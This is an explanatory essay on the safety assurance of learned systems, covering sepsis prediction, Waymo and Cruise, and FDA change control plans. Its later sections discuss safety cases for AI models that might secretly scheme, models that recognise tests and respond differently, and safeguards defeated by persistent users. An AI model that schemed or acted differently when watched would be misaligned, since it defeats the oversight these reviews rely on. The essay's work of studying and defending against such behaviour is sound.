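A deployed model can perform worse than its developer reported. In the best-known example, the hospital software company Epic supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Given one patient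 who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model ranked the first higher 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

At the alert threshold the hospital used, Epic's model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly. The study covered one hospital system, and Epic objected that it ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That objection supports requiring every hospital to validate a model on its own patients first.

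The same model also shows why output drift is worth monitoring. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients at 24 hospitals who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% in the weeks around the first COVID-19 cases. Hospitals could detect this rise without knowing which patients really had sepsis. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020.

A steady alert rate is weak evidence that a model still works, because new false alarms can replace correct alerts. To measure missed cases, a hospital has to review a random sample of patients who set off no alert. At Michigan, 1,000 such records would have contained about 54 cases of sepsis. Reviewers also have to account for treatment, because an alert that leads a doctor to prevent sepsis will look like a false alarm.

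Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so the 2021 figures describe an old version. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the original model did about as well as chance when predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis were excluded. The model had been learning partly from the doctors' suspicions. Validation should therefore use only information available while an alert could still help.

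### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

No other learned driving system has a comparable public record. The two most recent comparisons differ in who made them, what they counted and how far the cars had driven.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | The company's own researchers | A research institute funded by insurers |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
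| Crashes counted | Those with an injury, an inflated airbag, or a serious injury or death | Those a person would typically report to the police |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | 222 billion miles in the same places and years |
| Result | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with a serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |

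In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published the second comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its finding on injury crashes agrees with Waymo's, which matters because the institute's researchers decided independently which incidents were serious enough to count. The results varied widely between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

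Waymo's figure for the worst crashes is based on about 3 events, where human drivers would have had 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right. There were also fewer injury crashes than expected involving pedestrians (7 instead of 93) and cyclists (9 instead of 65), so the average does not conceal worse outcomes for any group Waymo counts separately.

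The choice of benchmark affects the size of the benefit more than whether there is one. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and many older cars, which is the "risk subsidy" problem that Koopman and Widen describe. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. This answers much of the objection, though Waymo also helped write that study.

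Quartz (2026) reports that outside analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to compare deaths. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, whether or not they were at fault. The comparison also leaves out freeways. Because it combines many software versions, it cannot show whether the latest one is as safe as the average.

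Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. The federal reports also contained hundreds of duplicates. Once these were removed, 736 crashes remained that happened on public roads with the automation engaged, and only 22% of those were serious enough to involve police. A standard should require every operator to report both incidents and exposure (miles, flights or patients) for each software version.

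### A software update that passed school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's cars usually did, but in autumn 2025 some stopped and then drove on while children were still boarding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, explains how an update caused this.

Waymo's cars had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a stopped car as blocking the bus and drove it forward. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the broad rollout. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 cars had a corrected version by 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations, and nobody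 had been hit.

In some ways the monitoring worked very well, because the company found the behaviour before anyone was hurt. Crash rates would not have revealed it. But the update had passed Waymo's checks, probably because the new predictions were better on average and the old rule had not changed. Testing a retrained component by itself cannot catch an error that appears only when another part of the system reacts to its output.

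The fix may not have been enough either. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after the fix. In one of them, the car had stopped correctly and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus's signals were active. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the employee answered "No" and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

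After retraining, developers should run the old and new versions of the whole system on the same recorded situations and compare the results case by case. If the new version corrects 40 failures and introduces 10, it fails less often overall, but someone needs to review the 10 new failures because they may all occur in one kind of situation, such as encounters with school buses.

### The FDA's change control plans

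Requiring a full new approval for every retraining would lead companies to put off improvements, but if no retraining required one, the original approval would soon describe a product that no longer exists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a compromise for medical devices called a predetermined change control plan.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally have to make a new submission to change a device. The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and its current advice on them is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

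A plan has three parts, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who analysed the guidance, stress that a manufacturer can make a change without a new submission only if it follows the authorised plan exactly.

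For example, the plan for a program that marks possible tumours on lung scans could allow retraining for two new makes of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one in every age group. The plan would not cover using the program on children when the FDA authorised it for adults, having it diagnose pneumonia, or letting it report results without a radiologist. It also would not cover releasing a version that failed its test, even narrowly. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, and IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, points out that these do not always require a new submission.

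The main strength of a plan is that the manufacturer and regulator agree on the pass mark before anyone has an update they want to release. A weakness is that every new version may be tested on the same data. After many attempts, one will pass partly by luck, as with the 100 candidate detectors, so a plan should include fresh test data and limit the number of tries. A plan also covers only foreseen effects. One that allowed "better prediction of other road users" would have permitted Waymo's August release unless it also required tests of the whole car's behavior.

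Few companies have used the option so far. A study of AI devices from 2023 to 2025 by Dabek and colleagues, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, found that most manufacturers had no plan and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve their devices. Some manufacturers may not know what they will want to change, and others may prefer to keep their model unchanged. There is little evidence yet on whether updates made under these plans are safer than those made under the ordinary rules. The idea would still suit a general standard, because it lets the sector's regulator decide which changes are small enough to agree on in advance.

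### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing part of her injury. Its software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and the programmed fallback for such a collision was to pull over.

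Cruise's incomplete reports to the authorities damaged the company more than the crash itself did. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had shown regulators a video the day after the crash without mentioning the dragging. Connection problems may have kept some regulators from seeing the end of the video. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

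Cruise estimated in its recall that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week, which NHTSA gives as Waymo's rate in 2025, would have one every 5 to 50 weeks. Counting incidents would not have given useful warning of such a crash, so safety depends almost entirely on learning as much as possible from the first one. A standard should require operators to send the regulator the complete recordings, sensor data and software version within a fixed time, instead of their own summary.

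### Who can withdraw a system?

California could stop Cruise because the state issues permits. NHTSA, the federal regulator, relies more on investigations and recalls, and a software recall need not take any cars off the road. Waymo had updated every car before it filed the school-bus recall. When schools in Austin reported 19 violations, Topka, who heads defect investigations at NHTSA, asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school-bus times as the schools had requested. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company refused to suspend service because it considered its latest fixes sufficient. The National Academies committee wants regulators to move away from investigating after accidents and to make manufacturers demonstrate safety before broad use.

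Withdrawing the cars can also cause harm. If Waymo's comparison is right, and average human drivers would cover the same distance instead, every million miles the cars do not drive means about three more injury crashes. That is a good reason not to shut down a whole fleet over a problem in one kind of situation, but it does little to justify letting the cars keep driving in that situation.

California's 2026 rules let the state restrict a fleet by location, speed, weather or size, and Waymo's freeway driving soon led to such a restriction. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May after cars drove into closed construction zones, and recalled almost 4,000 vehicles in June. It later resumed the rides. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that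 three cars entered another closure on 5 November, and that the next day one tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November the state banned driverless Waymo cars from freeways but let them continue on other streets. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every state and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

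The restriction removed the part of the operating domain where the evidence had failed, which Waymo's crash comparison had never covered. The state now wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but it has not announced a pass mark. Because one fix has already failed, a regulator should have less confidence in the next one before testing and ask for more evidence. Waymo still drives on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. It would be reasonable to require a long run of real closures handled correctly under their supervision before the cars drive there alone again.

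## Can the same framework cover language models and AI agents?

A pedestrian detector has one job, and its developers choose the data, tests and backups for that job. Companies now also sell general-purpose models, which can do thousands of jobs that nobody listed in advance. Most are language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of writing and then to follow instructions. An AI agent is such a model with access to tools. It can search records, run programs or operate equipment, and use the results to choose its next step.

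Standards for learned components mostly exclude language models. The medical guidance ISO/TS 24971-2 excludes devices that use them, and aviation's draft ED-324 covers only supervised learning. TR 5469 covers all AI, but a language model that performs a safety function would probably belong to its Class III, for which no accepted methods exist. Developers could then use the model only where it cannot affect the safety function.

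### Five assumptions that weaken

| Assumption | Pedestrian detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded task | Marks pedestrians in images | Responds to whatever someone asks |
| A stated operating domain | Rural roads in daylight | No natural boundary |
| A fixed input format | Images of one size from one camera | Text of any length, images, files and results from tools |
| Access to the training data | Developers can search and correct it | Customers can seldom see it |
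| A supplier who knows the use | The car maker specifies it | Hospitals, banks and schools buy the same model |

The operating domain is the hardest of these to restore. A car can check that its rain sensor is dry, but no sensor shows whether a nurse's question is a "routine medication query". Usually another language model has to read the question and decide, and both models may misread it in the same way. Developers also cannot list every permitted question. A thousand common words make 10³⁰ possible ten-word instructions. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, there would be a trillion to list, compared with 600 million entries in the ACAS Xu tables.

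Differences in wording also make tests harder to count. "Keep the valve below 40%" and "don't let the valve reach 40%" mean the same thing to a plant operator, but a model may respond to them differently, so testers need to try both. But if they write ten versions of each of 300 requests, they have run closer to 300 independent tests than 3,000.

A hospital that cannot search a model's training data cannot show that its test questions were absent from that data. It can instead write new questions from recent records that the supplier never had. This makes the test independent of the training data, but it doesn't help the hospital trace an error to the data that caused it.

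*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which that company can update without notice. A hospital that tested the March version could end up using an April version it has never tested. A standard could require suppliers to keep each tested version available for a stated period and to announce its withdrawal well in advance.

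### Templates for a model that keeps changing

Engineers write a conventional safety case around a design they already understand. Lee and colleagues argue that developers discover what a general-purpose model can do only after training it, so developers must revise the safety case as they learn more. Lee and colleagues sort the parts of a safety case into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, and provide templates for combining them. They also propose that developers, outside validators and a public registry share one record of each version.

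One of Lee and colleagues' four reusable patterns deals with tasks that have no agreed correct answer. Developers compare the model with the people or software that did the job before, and argue that it adds no more than an acceptable amount of risk. This resembles the French GAMAB criterion and shares its weakness, which is that the old way of working may never have been good enough. Lee and colleagues note that many of these baselines were never formally certified. The other patterns cover abilities discovered in testing, updates to the model, and risk thresholds for deploying it.

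Like AMLAS, the templates leave someone else to decide how strong the evidence must be.

### A car that takes instructions

A vision-language-action model takes in images and words and produces movements. SimLingo, one such model, drives a simulated car using a camera and can respond to a passenger's instructions. Responding to instructions creates a hazard that SMIRK did not have, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

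Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. They began with the car industry's usual hazard analysis and worked out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. They then listed safe instructions and what should happen when the car follows them, which the usual method leaves out. They used these lists to write two reusable arguments, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts suitable ones.

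It makes sense to require a car both to refuse unsafe instructions and to accept safe ones, just as SMIRK had to avoid both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. A passenger who shouts "stop" may have seen a child the camera missed, so a car that refuses too readily is also dangerous. Yu and colleagues have a different reason for wanting the car to accept safe instructions, which is to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. A standard would have to replace the penalty points with a measure of harm.

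The same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the traffic around the car, so testers have to label each instruction together with the traffic. To show that the car obeys fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous instructions in each of the nine situations, they would need 27,000 tests in total without a failure. A simulator can run that many, but the instructions should resemble what real passengers will say, and passengers may speak differently once they learn which instructions the car obeys. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately hostile instructions to future work, and their case applies only inside the simulator.

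### What reviewers found missing in DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model internally. Its main claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of that safety case using the Assurance 2.0 method. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Bloomfield helped to develop Assurance 2.0, so the review is not a neutral test of the method, but the main gaps it found would concern most safety engineers.

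DeepMind had not defined the system, so the reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. This matters because a model that can only write text is far less dangerous than the same model with permission to change a company's software. "Internal deployment" was equally unclear, since it could mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. SMIRK's developers, by contrast, specified the type of road, the weather and the number of pedestrians.

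There was no criticality classification either, so readers could not judge whether the evidence was strong enough for the danger. Barrett and colleagues assessed criticality themselves using the car industry's three factors. Severity was high because the case concerned severe harm, exposure could be high if the model was used across Google, and it was uncertain whether people could control a failure. They concluded that the system needed very rigorous evidence. They also had to define severe harm, and chose a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

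DeepMind's safety case did not clearly state the conditions under which it was valid. While a detector's safety case can become outdated when traffic changes, DeepMind's could become outdated as the company improved its model, because the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which would also make it more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, much as UL 4600 requires measurements that would reveal a false claim.

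It was also unclear whether the case covered harm from ordinary mistakes. The reviewers give the example of the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, although nobody intended harm.

The review shows what was missing from the published document, but DeepMind may have known more than it published. The company had only limited contact with the reviewers, who could not tell whether it had used the case to make a decision or written it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing it, and said that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

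### OpenAI's safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It also recommended that governments consider using these safety cases to check compliance with future rules. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) still described the debate about such cases as "nascent".

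OpenAI published initial guidelines that September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning could continue. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The journalist 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team must answer it. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

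In November, OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it combines several kinds of safeguard from training to release. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. After release, it relies more on the model's training to behave as intended, on filters that block dangerous requests, and on investigating misuse.

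The dissenting report is a good way to find defeaters, and a veto gives reviewers more power than the Nimrod's independent adviser appears to have used. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Outside assessors could help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This gives them better access than DeepMind's reviewers had, but not a regulator's power to refuse approval.

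A hospital could not simply reuse a safety case of this kind, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns catastrophic and systemic risks, while a hospital needs to know how often the model misreads a dose. A machine that can injure people also needs its own conventional shutdown, which must work much faster than OpenAI's and without a connection to the supplier. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a car travelling at 70 km/h covers about 680 metres in that time.

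### Why a failure rate can mislead

One way to estimate the risk from a frontier model is to multiply the number of attempts to cause harm by the model's effect on each attempt and the harm that would follow. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and that the model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The expected number of additional deaths is

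10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 per year.

The answer would be 10 if the model raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, and 1,000 if it raised it by ten points. Such attacks are too rare for records to show which figure is closest. Car makers also have to estimate rare deaths, but they can count pedestrians and measure how often a detector misses them.

Barrett and colleagues considered a different calculation, based on how much more likely each test result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a model without a dangerous ability has a 95% chance of showing no sign of it in a test, and a model with the ability has a 20% chance. A clean result is then 4.75 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. Ten independent clean results would be about 5.8 million times as likely. But if all ten tests share a flaw that hides the ability, they may provide little more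 evidence than one test, leaving the combined figure close to 4.75.

The reviewers gave no numerical estimates because they considered the inputs highly subjective and the tests too closely related, and because the main dispute was whether the tests represented real use at all. They instead described DeepMind's results as moderate support for claims about the tasks in its tests but only weak support for claims about the model in deployment.

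Deliberate misuse causes a different problem because people who want harmful output will look for requests that produce it. Fog, by contrast, does not become more common because a detector performs badly in it. Suppose 1 ordinary request in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. Someone who makes ten ordinary requests a day would encounter a failure about once in 27 years. But someone who has found a request that works may be able to repeat it, and the safeguards could then fail almost every time. Developers therefore need to report how much effort skilled testers needed to defeat the safeguards, as well as how often ordinary requests get past them by chance.

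Failure statistics also assume that a component behaves the same way in tests as in use. A language model may recognise a test and respond differently, and 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for teams to track this. Suppose an assessor thinks that a model is 90% likely to be safe, 9% likely to be unsafe in a way that tests would reveal, and 1% likely to be unsafe only outside tests. Even an unlimited number of clean tests could raise the assessor's confidence that it is safe only to

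0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.01) = 98.9%.

That may be enough for a program that drafts letters, but not for one that could kill hundreds of people. To become more confident, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, or a design in which other parts of the system prevent the harm.

Shadow mode can provide some of that evidence. A model can receive the same live readings from a power station as it would in real use, while its advice goes only into a log. This works well for a model that gives one piece of advice at a time, but less well for an agent, because the agent's actions are not carried out and so cannot affect the readings it receives next.

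### Approving one use at a time

A regulator can approve one version of a general-purpose model for one job, with fixed inputs, a short list of permitted outputs and continued monitoring, without deciding whether the model is safe for everything. These limits restore much of what made the pedestrian detector possible to assess. Lee and colleagues apply their templates to one such narrow use, a government system that evaluates tenders. Mistakes there can waste money or be unfair to a bidder but are unlikely to injure anyone. The example is therefore better evidence that people can write such a case than that it would protect a patient.

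A hospital might use a language model to list the medicines and doses in a doctor's notes for a pharmacist to check. If the hospital tested the model on 3,000 of its own recent records and found no dangerous errors, this would support a claim that the model makes them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 records, as long as the hospital keeps the same version and the notes stay similar. The hospital should still review a random sample of records in full, because a pharmacist who rarely sees an error may stop looking carefully. If the program counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must manage these risks without the detailed guidance that ISO provides for other machine learning devices.

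Power grids are a more favourable example. Before maintenance, a control room has to open and close switches in an order that does not overload any line. An agent could propose an order, a conventional program could calculate the load on every line after each step, and an operator could take several minutes to approve the plan. The agent could make mistakes fairly often without causing harm, because an independent program can check an answer much more easily than it can produce one, which is not the case in pedestrian detection. The operator must still make sure that the agent cannot send commands to the switches directly.

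An agent that controls a chemical plant is harder to check, even if engineers limit it to twelve temperature settings that are each safe individually. If it chooses a setting once a minute, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences in an hour, and some of them may make the temperature swing dangerously. Engineers therefore need to limit how quickly the setting changes as well as its value, and keep a conventional shutdown system that the agent cannot alter. If the agent's choices can make that system act more often, the agent belongs at TR 5469's level C rather than level D, which is much easier to meet.

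All three approvals depend on keeping the use narrow. The surrounding software should accept only permitted inputs, discard any output that is not on the list, and give an agent only the tools it needs for the job. Telling a model to discuss only medicines is not enough, because that relies on the model itself, whose reliability is in doubt.

There is a good objection to using a general-purpose model at all in these cases. If a job is narrow enough to specify and test, a smaller model trained only for that job may do it just as well, and engineers can examine it more thoroughly. The larger model's main advantage is its broad knowledge. That knowledge helps most in situations nobody foresaw, where there is also the least evidence that the model works.

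A safe way to use that knowledge is to let the model make a machine more cautious but never less cautious. For example, a vision-language model might recognise a horse-drawn carriage that a car's ordinary detector had not been trained on. The car's software could allow the model to slow the car gently, but not to speed it up or cancel emergency braking. Developers should leave any benefit from the model out of the safety calculation until they have measured how often it helps, and they would still need to limit its false alarms.
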